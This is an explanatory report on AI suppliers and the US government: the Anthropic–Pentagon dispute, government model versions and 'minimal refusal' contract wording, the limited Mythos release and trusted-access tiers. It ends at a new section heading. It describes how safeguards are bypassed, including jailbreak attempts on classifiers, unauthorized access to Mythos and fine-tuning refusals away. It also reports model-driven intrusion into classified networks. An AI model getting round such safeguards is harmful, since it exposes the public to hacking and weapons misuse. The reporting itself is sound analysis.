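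The published extracts support that answer only in part. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The broader phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date. The extracts cite the surveillance laws by the year Congress passed them, but lawyers do this even after a law has been amended. An unpublished clause may settle the matter. If the two sides disagree about what the law permits, the government's own lawyers will usually decide first, and on a classified network the supplier may not learn that the question came up.

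Technical limits, such as training a model to refuse a task or adding a filter that blocks it, apply regardless of what the law or the contract permits, even when nobody at the developer can see the request. If Congress tightened the law, the model would keep answering newly illegal requests until someone updated it. Existing refusals would also remain in place if Congress loosened the law.

Technical limits are also crude. A model receives the text of a request but cannot reliably check whether the person has a warrant or a valid order, so it will refuse some legitimate work, as the commercial version of Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A customer that objects can ask for a version that refuses less or, if it controls the weights, fine-tune the refusals away. OpenAI can run and update its filters only while its contract gives it that right.

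The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this position less secure. If a supplier can be a supply chain risk because its restrictions might "deny" a lawful use, a filter that blocks the use seems to qualify at least as easily as a contract term that only forbids it. The Pentagon could make that argument against OpenAI's safeguards if it became dissatisfied with them.

Contract terms can restrain a customer that honors them, and technical limits can restrain even a customer that breaks its contract. Neither restrains a customer that can switch to another supplier.

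### Should the government or the supplier draw the line?

The best argument for the government starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can check the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic's management. The America First Policy Institute, a group allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

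Two episodes gave this some support. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. An officer in the middle of an operation would hardly have time to do that. Later, in a conversation with another software vendor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Anthropic did not try to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

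The government has also argued that it cannot inspect a model as it would hardware. Its lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that ordinary evaluation fails, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This description is fair, but it applies equally to the OpenAI, Google and xAI models that the Pentagon kept using.

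Anthropic's best argument is that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not, which gives its view on reliability some weight. Its view on surveillance rests on a moral and political judgment. It has no special expertise there, but it is as free as any other company to turn down work.

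Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, but they disagree about whether it may also penalize a company that says no. Anthropic's refusal gave it little of the "veto power" over military operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Three days before making that accusation, Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the Pentagon has since moved most of its classified work to them.

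The accusation would be stronger if all the leading developers refused the same uses, because a few companies could then keep an elected government from using a capability it had a legal right to use. This is plausible, since OpenAI wrote that several other developers generally share its red lines. Congress could reduce the conflict by writing its own rules for AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would give the limits a democratic basis and address Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date. A supplier might still disagree with the new rules, and the courts would still have to decide what the government may do to a company that refuses.

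## Are government versions more capable, or only less restricted?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what the military may do with Claude. The companies that supply the military's models have published much less about how those models differ from the public versions.

Most government versions appear to be commercial models running on more secure systems. Anthropic is the only developer that claims new skills for its government version, Claude Gov, and it says the model also refuses less. No supplier appears to have published benchmark scores for its government version, so outsiders cannot verify or measure the claimed gains.

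### Five government versions

| Version | Approved for | New skills claimed? | Fewer refusals claimed? | Public model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Classified work | Yes | Yes, with classified information | Sonnet 4.5 for one release, judging by its name |
| ChatGPT Gov | Depends on the agency's own cloud | No | No | GPT-4o at launch |
| ChatGPT Mil | Sensitive unclassified work (Level 5) | No | No | Not named |
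| Grok for Government | Sensitive unclassified work (Level 5) | No | No | "Grok family" |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | Sensitive unclassified work (Level 5) | None known | None known | Not named |

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025. Anthropic says that, besides its skills with intelligence documents and languages, the model understands complex cybersecurity data better and refuses less often when handling classified information. It also says the Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement does not identify the public model behind Claude Gov. The name of a later release, Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, suggests that Anthropic started from the public Sonnet 4.5, but does not show how much Anthropic changed it.

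Claude for Government is a separate product from the Gov models, despite the similar name. Anthropic offers the Gov models only for classified work on Amazon's cloud, according to *Claude for government*, its page for public-sector buyers. Claude for Government is an app that runs the company's commercial models in an approved environment, and state agencies, local agencies and contractors can buy it too. It has fewer features than the business version, with no website or phone app.

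OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. It was much like the company's ordinary business product, but an agency could run it in its own Microsoft cloud and so control the security of its data. At launch it offered GPT-4o, which was then also OpenAI's main public model.

ChatGPT Mil, which joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, comes from the same government business. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised a custom product in an approved government cloud and said military data would stay there and would not be used to train its public models. AWS makes a similar promise to ordinary customers of its model service. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up for a particular job), and says more features will follow.

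A defense official told Tucker that engineers had built the product to be "separate from the commercial model". This more likely means a separate copy in a separate environment than a model with different weights, because the official was explaining why sensitive data cannot go on a commercial service.

Grok for Government arrived the same day from Starshield AI, the name Elon Musk's company uses to supply it. The Department of War advertises a choice of Auto, Fast and Expert modes, "playbooks" that store working methods for reuse, and "deep-thinking inference", which lets the model reason for longer. These are features of the product around the model, and the announcement does not mention any military training of the model. The Pentagon's earlier announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, described the systems only as "based on the Grok family of models",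 which could mean several different models.

The Pentagon announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that Google's Gemini for Government was the first product on the portal. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, calls it the department's "special version of Gemini", but the only special feature the article mentions is its approval for Level 5 data. Tucker adds that the military versions of both Gemini and ChatGPT have extra security functions.

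### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

In September 2026 The Intercept published details of a version of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, numbered P00003, which it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to its article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI's tasks included the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document did not describe the kinds of requests that the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing.

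OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document was an earlier draft by the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

There is some reason for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

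Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. His statement would be true even if an earlier, since-replaced version had contained it. Evans's denial is broader and covers every contract OpenAI has signed. The February 6 signatures don't settle whether a signed contract contained the phrase, because a draft and the final text could have the same version number. Publishing the final P00003 probably would, but neither side gave it to The Intercept.

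Nobody seriously disputes that the Pentagon asked for such a model, because OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. The "Mission Models" heading from the disputed draft remains in the February 27 version of the contract, which covers classified networks, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean that the model itself rarely refuses but separate filters still check its work. A day after signing the February 27 version, OpenAI wrote that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. It added that other AI developers had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these developers, but Anthropic's own account of Claude Gov supports the part about reduced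 guardrails.

The Pentagon had a practical reason to ask for less restricted models. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Officers with legal authority to do that work would get the same refusal, even if the model could do it well.

### When fewer refusals amount to more ability

Anthropic lists fewer refusals among the ways in which Claude Gov offers "enhanced performance". OpenAI opposes removing key safeguards for national security work, but it too describes the purpose of doing so as enhancing performance. To a user, a refusal and a failure have the same immediate result, which is that the work doesn't get done. A simple formula separates the two:

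useful output = share of requests attempted × success rate when attempted

In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds at 70% of the tasks it attempts but attempts only 40% of an intelligence analyst's requests, so it gives a useful result for 28% of them. A version with the same skill that attempts 98% gives a useful result for about 69%, almost two and a half times as many. Greater skill alone could not achieve this, because even a model that never failed would be useful for only 40% of requests if it still refused the rest.

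Removing refusals helps much less with ordinary office work. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that one use of ChatGPT Mil is filling out travel forms, which a public model has little reason to refuse. If a model attempts 98% of such requests and succeeds at 70% of those it attempts, removing every remaining refusal adds only 1.4 percentage points to its overall success rate. Fewer refusals therefore matter most in work that resembles what public safeguards exist to prevent, such as hacking or choosing targets.

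The example assumes that the model is as good at the requests it used to refuse as at the others. It may be worse, since its developer had little reason to train it on them. If it succeeds at only half of the newly attempted requests, the overall success rate is 57% instead of 69%.

Wrong answers increase too. In the original example, the restricted model answers 12% of all requests wrongly, and the less restricted one answers 29% wrongly. A refusal is obvious, but an analyst may not notice a wrong answer, so a client that has refusals removed needs to check the model's work more carefully.

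Even rare refusals can matter when a model works as an agent, because one refusal can stop a long task. If a model has a 2% chance of refusing at each step of a 20-step task, independently of the other steps, it will get through the task without a refusal only about 67% of the time.

Training a model in a new skill can also change how often it refuses. A model that understands intelligence reports better may stop mistaking harmless requests about them for dangerous ones. In that case, the client gets fewer refusals even though the developer has not loosened any rule.

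A single benchmark score is hard to interpret because, if the test counts refusals as failures, a less restricted version will score higher even when its skill is unchanged. A fair comparison would give the public and government versions the same tasks and report the share of tasks each attempted and its success rate on those it attempted. The military test data that the Pentagon can share under its 2025 agreements might be suitable for this comparison.

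A model that refuses less can give its users a capability that others lack, even if its weights contain no new knowledge. This requires that every publicly available model either refuses the same work or can't do it. Developers can create this difference for private clients too, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, which are the same model with different safeguards.

### Training on classified data

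A model trained on secret material could have knowledge that no public model has. When a user gives Claude a classified report, the text goes into the prompt and the weights stay the same. Training on the report would change the weights, making what the model learned available to every later user.

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. A defense official expected this training to make the models more accurate and effective at certain tasks. The Pentagon did not comment.

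The training would take place in accredited data centers on a copy of the model, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes the same report. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the developer's staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well the models performed on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

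This was the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on classified data. Previous contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. No public evidence shows that this training has begun. Anthropic's 2025 plan to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data may not involve classified data, because much of the Pentagon's data is unclassified.

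Training a model on classified data could help it with a situation that resembles a past event the public never learned about, an example given in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*. The model might also learn jargon, report formats and kinds of imagery that are missing from public data. The gain would probably be smaller when one or two documents contain the answer, since a model can already read those without being trained on them. Any estimate of the gain is a guess until someone publishes test results, which may never happen for a classified model.

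Training a model on classified data also creates a security problem inside the Pentagon. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used one such model, it could reveal information to staff without the right clearance. An office can check a person's clearance before opening a file, but it has no equally reliable way to restrict access to what a model has learned. The safest solution may be a separate model for each group of cleared users, which would cost more and give each model less data to learn from.

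### Specialist training and computing power

Fine-tuning on less sensitive data can also produce real differences. Claude Gov's claimed gains in languages and dialects are the best example, because a public model may handle a dialect badly if few paying customers use it. This advantage is narrow and may not last, since a new general model could be better at the dialect than an older specialist one.

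There is little public evidence that government users get more computing power. Grok's Expert mode lets them choose how long the model reasons, but the Pentagon has not said how much computing power each user may have. A former defense official told Tucker that preparing a model for GenAI.mil includes finding enough computing resources. The portal has to serve a large workforce, and *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 1.7 million people already use it.

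Civilian agencies can also face limits. Anthropic sells Claude for Government as prepaid usage with a hard spending cap. A small classified program could still get far more computing power per user than any private customer.

### How far does security approval set government users back?

The wait for security approval works against all these advantages. DISA builds the secure environment for GenAI.mil. The NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out, according to Tucker's former official, who called the whole process "arduous".

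Both products that joined the portal in August 2026 were late. When the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI on December 22, 2025, staff were due to get Grok as soon as early 2026 (Chu, 2025, *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*). They waited more than eight months. The launch came more than a year after the original contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026).

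OpenAI announced its own product for the portal on February 9, 2026. In June the company expected to launch it in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). Staff got access to it on August 31, almost seven months after the announcement.

These dates show how late the products were, but not how old their models were. The launch announcements don't give a model version, and a supplier may have switched to a newer model during the wait.

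Claude offers better evidence about the age of the models themselves. In June 2025 Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reported that government customers had been getting Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through AWS. Anthropic had released both in March 2024, and by June 2025 the public had Claude 4. Some classified users already had the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Amazon's Top Secret cloud, but that model was also about a year old.

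The delay was much shorter for a later model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the public version at the end of September 2025, and Amazon's Secret cloud offered the Claude Gov version before the end of that year. The gap was about three months at most, so a classified network does not have to be a full generation behind.

Unclassified government services can get new models even sooner. Claude for Government typically gets them shortly after their commercial release, and Anthropic says in *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* that agencies now get new capabilities "on the same cadence" as commercial users. Features have sometimes taken longer than models. An earlier Anthropic help page said the product had the latest commercial models but lacked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which Anthropic has since added. The wait also depends on the cloud, because AWS authorizes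 each model separately for its US government cloud.

Delay can leave classified users with fewer models to choose from. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in March 2026, describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon had signed agreements with all four developers about eight months earlier. Someone working with classified files could not switch to ChatGPT or Gemini for a task that either did better, although a member of the public could. Security testing caused some of the delay, but OpenAI says it also held back from classified work at first because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready.

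Specialist training is likely to make the wait longer, because someone has to repeat it for each stronger general model. Until that is done, those users may have to choose between an older model trained for their work and a newer one without that training, if the newer one is even available on their network.

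## Who gets the strongest models before the public, and how long does the head start last?

Slow security approval often leaves government users with older models than the public has. Anthropic reversed that order in cybersecurity on April 7, 2026, when it gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 chosen organizations and declined to sell it to anyone else. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, 63 days later, on June 9. But Fable 5 passes most security requests to a weaker model, so vetted clients kept their head start in cybersecurity, the skill that had made Mythos Preview famous, even though it had ended for other work.

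### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at hacking. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company attributed the model's skill to its general strength in programming and reasoning.

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-days, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

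Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic expected it to spread before long. Through Project Glasswing, the company planned to let the organizations behind the most important software fix its flaws first. Anthropic published details only of flaws that already had a fix. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now.

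The announcement listed 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

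On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

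By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing them had become slower than finding them.

### How Mythos and Fable became one model

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it describes as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5 immediately, and everyone else could buy Fable 5.

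Filters called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. At launch they looked for cybersecurity work, most biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When they detected one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. An accountant could therefore buy nearly everything a Glasswing member had, but a professional network security tester would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8.

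On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model to the public. A week later, it called its own safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public version came less than three months after a model that was too disruptive for any existing safeguard.

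Anthropic says it deliberately made the filters too broad, accepting that they would catch harmless requests. Outsiders in a reward program spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them on almost any request. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made some progress toward one in a short first trial.

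Customers soon temporarily lost access to both models when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch them off. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported on June 27 that the government had agreed to restore some access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic has kept pairing the Fable and Mythos names. Fable 5.1 reached the public on September 1, according to mythos.one's user guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Version 5.2 of both followed on November 9, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one model with different safeguards. They also cost the same, so a client needs approval rather than more money to use Mythos.

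Test scores show that the remaining difference between Mythos and Fable is narrow. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists separate Mythos scores only where Fable's safeguards interfere. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the page gives a version 5.2 score only for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many flagged requests in these fields still go to less capable models.

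### Which governments had Mythos?

A source told Axios that the NSA was one of the unnamed organizations in the first group (*Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court. Another source said other parts of the Pentagon were also using Mythos.

Press reports suggest that the NSA's use of Mythos moved from defense toward attack. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first ran the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and later began to explore offensive operations. The Financial Times was the source for the last step. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites the same story as saying that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside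 the agency to help adapt the model. The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to help break into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers took part in any live operation.

Describing tests on the government's classified networks, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to get into "almost all" of them. Warner said this account came from the general who heads the NSA. A US official later confirmed in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that the model had found vulnerabilities, which is a weaker claim than Warner's. The NSA declined to comment.

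Even a favored agency can lose access. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some NSA offices no longer had the newer model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian infrastructure from banks to power plants, waited much longer. Anthropic briefed it on Mythos Preview but did not include it in the first group to get access, Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The reason is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the White House's national cyber director was negotiating access for civilian agencies. The Commerce Department's AI testing center was reportedly already trying the model.

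CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, probably within days of Fable 5's public release, judging by Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). A US official said the White House had still not set clear rules for using Mythos. By July the agency was using the model to search government code for flaws, according to a Reuters report cited in Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*.

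Britain was the first foreign country to get access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview around the model's launch, and the NSA's British counterparts have said that they could use the model through the institute. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The model completed one of these attacks in full in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

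The June expansion brought in other allies. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries besides Britain, along with NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The European talks stalled after four or five meetings, The Next Web reports, and European Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to press their case. Japan's digital minister welcomed the access for "like-minded nations", but the government did not disclose whether companies outside finance had it, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*.

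In April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group interested in unreleased models had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. The report relies on an unnamed member of the group. CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) noted the irony that the group had access before CISA did. If the report is right, a few hobbyists got around the restriction within weeks, and better-funded attackers could have tried as well. Each organization added to such a program is another that has to keep its access secure.

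### How to qualify for fewer refusals

Project Glasswing was at first limited to organizations that Anthropic chose. OpenAI was already running a program that security professionals could apply to join, and Anthropic later expanded its own program in a similar way.

OpenAI set out three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The public gets GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained that model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

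OpenAI illustrates the levels of access with a security flaw that is already public. The standard model won't write a program that exploits it. For users with trusted access, the model writes one for a test environment but won't run it against a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber will, on the understanding that the user has permission to attack that machine.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 6, and all three include the latest Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

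| Program or tier | Who can qualify | Who checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | OpenAI | Malware analysis, checking patches, exploits for testing |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI, with stronger checks | Authorized attacks on live systems |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers | Anthropic | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
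| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations with professional attack testers, up to 75 users | Anthropic | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations that test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | Anthropic and the US government | The most severe techniques |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers | Anthropic | Looser biology safeguards |

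The checks get stricter with each Anthropic tier. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should get an answer in about two days. A company applying for Red Team Access needs background checks on its staff and proof of expertise, such as credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller testing firm without that proof can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic sets no target date for decisions on Specialized Access because it and the US government review every application in depth.

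Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also keeps most customers' data to look for misuse. On resale, OpenAI forbids approved customers to extend their access to their own clients, while Anthropic allows some services and products if it has approved each one.

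Biology access started smaller. In June, Anthropic planned to give a few researchers access to a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. That version would keep its cyber safeguards, so that a drug company would not also gain hacking capabilities. Comparable public terms are hard to find for a biology program at OpenAI or for any trusted-access program at Google.

### How long the head starts lasted

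The 63 days run from Anthropic's announcement on April 7 to the public release of Fable 5. Many Glasswing partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start may have been closer to three months. The organizations added on June 2 had at most a week before the public could buy Fable 5.

The wait was longer for security work. Anthropic announced on August 21, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), that companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. These companies would receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but couldn't give the model other instructions. Individuals could not apply for direct use until October.

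| What clients got early | First selected clients (2026) | Wider release (2026) | Head start | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model for general work | April 7 | June 9, to the public (Fable 5) | 63 days | Most cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| The same, for the organizations added in June | June 2 or later | June 9, to the public | 7 days at most | The same |
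| Mythos-class scans of a company's own code | April 7 | August 21, to Enterprise customers | 136 days | Direct use of the model |
| Direct use of Mythos for defensive security | April 7 | October 6, to individuals who pass checks | 182 days | Writing exploits and break-in tests |
| Version 5.1 | No earlier date known | September 1, to the public | None known | Cybersecurity and biology |
| Version 5.2 | November 9 | November 9, to the public | None | Cybersecurity and biology |
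| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 | GPT-5.5 since late April | None for the underlying skill | Authorized attacks on live systems |

The head start for general work had ended by June. The head start for security work shrank in steps as Anthropic let more people apply, but anyone who does not apply or who fails the checks is still at a disadvantage.

A client's lead also depends on what other developers sell. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far ahead Mythos Preview was. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compares scores with the trend among earlier models. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend would have reached seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An early version of Mythos had scored close to GPT-5.5, which is partly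 why some observers saw no big difference between them.

Most of those tests measure the ability to exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter.

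If other developers had stayed on the trend, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many would do so within 6 to 12 months. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack, Epoch AI listed 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 67.6% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with the safeguards off. Anthropic warns that each developer's score comes from different tasks, so the figures can't be compared exactly. Still, GPT-6 Cyber's score is far enough above Mythos Preview's to suggest that others had caught up by the end of the year.

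### Was it fair to give some defenders more time?

The best reason to start with a few large suppliers is that when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers get the fix in an ordinary update, even if they have never heard of Mythos. Releasing the model to everyone on the same day would have let attackers search for the same flaws before the repairs were ready.

That benefit depends on how fast the flaws get fixed. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organizations that concluded attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many defenders in the near term, because patching is slower than finding flaws. CyberScoop also reports that users of Opus 4.8, a public model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Anthropic's security product, so some of the work that Glasswing was meant to speed up did not need Mythos.

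Security specialists were calmer than governments. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described their reaction a month after the release as measured. But a quiet month could mean that the model was less dangerous than Anthropic thought or that the restriction was working.

Critics of the program can fairly complain that the public does not know who benefited. Anthropic named 11 outside partners in April. It declined to name the organizations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Security is a plausible reason, since a list of members would point attackers to companies with many newly found flaws still to fix. But the secrecy also concealed the NSA's membership. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it has a reason to keep a flaw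 quiet and use it, which is the opposite of the program's stated purpose.

Membership also had commercial value. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and competitors outside the program could not offer customers the same tool. JPMorganChase was the only bank on the public list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the right place for this kind of work. Under the October rules, Anthropic still makes the decisions, and the US government is involved at the highest tier.

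Smaller organizations were the least likely to get access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In June, about 200 organizations had Mythos, at most 0.1% of that number. For the first two months, a small water company could not turn to CISA for help with Mythos either, because CISA had no access. The August scans and the October tiers addressed much of this complaint, but only four to six months after the first partners began.

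Others doubt that withholding Mythos protected anyone. More than 100 security experts wrote to the US government in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that models with published weights had made the debate irrelevant. If these critics are right, the restriction did little to stop attackers, and organizations without access missed less than they feared.

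Epoch AI's findings suggest that these critics are more accurate about discovering flaws than about exploiting them. Defenders mostly need to discover flaws, which earlier models already did well. Attackers also need working exploits, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at producing them. On that evidence, a short delay probably held attackers back more than it did the defenders who had to wait.

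## Can export controls keep a closed model from foreigners?

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. But on June 12, 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to keep both models from foreigners unless it had an export license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether using a closed model over the internet counts as an export.

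### How export controls work

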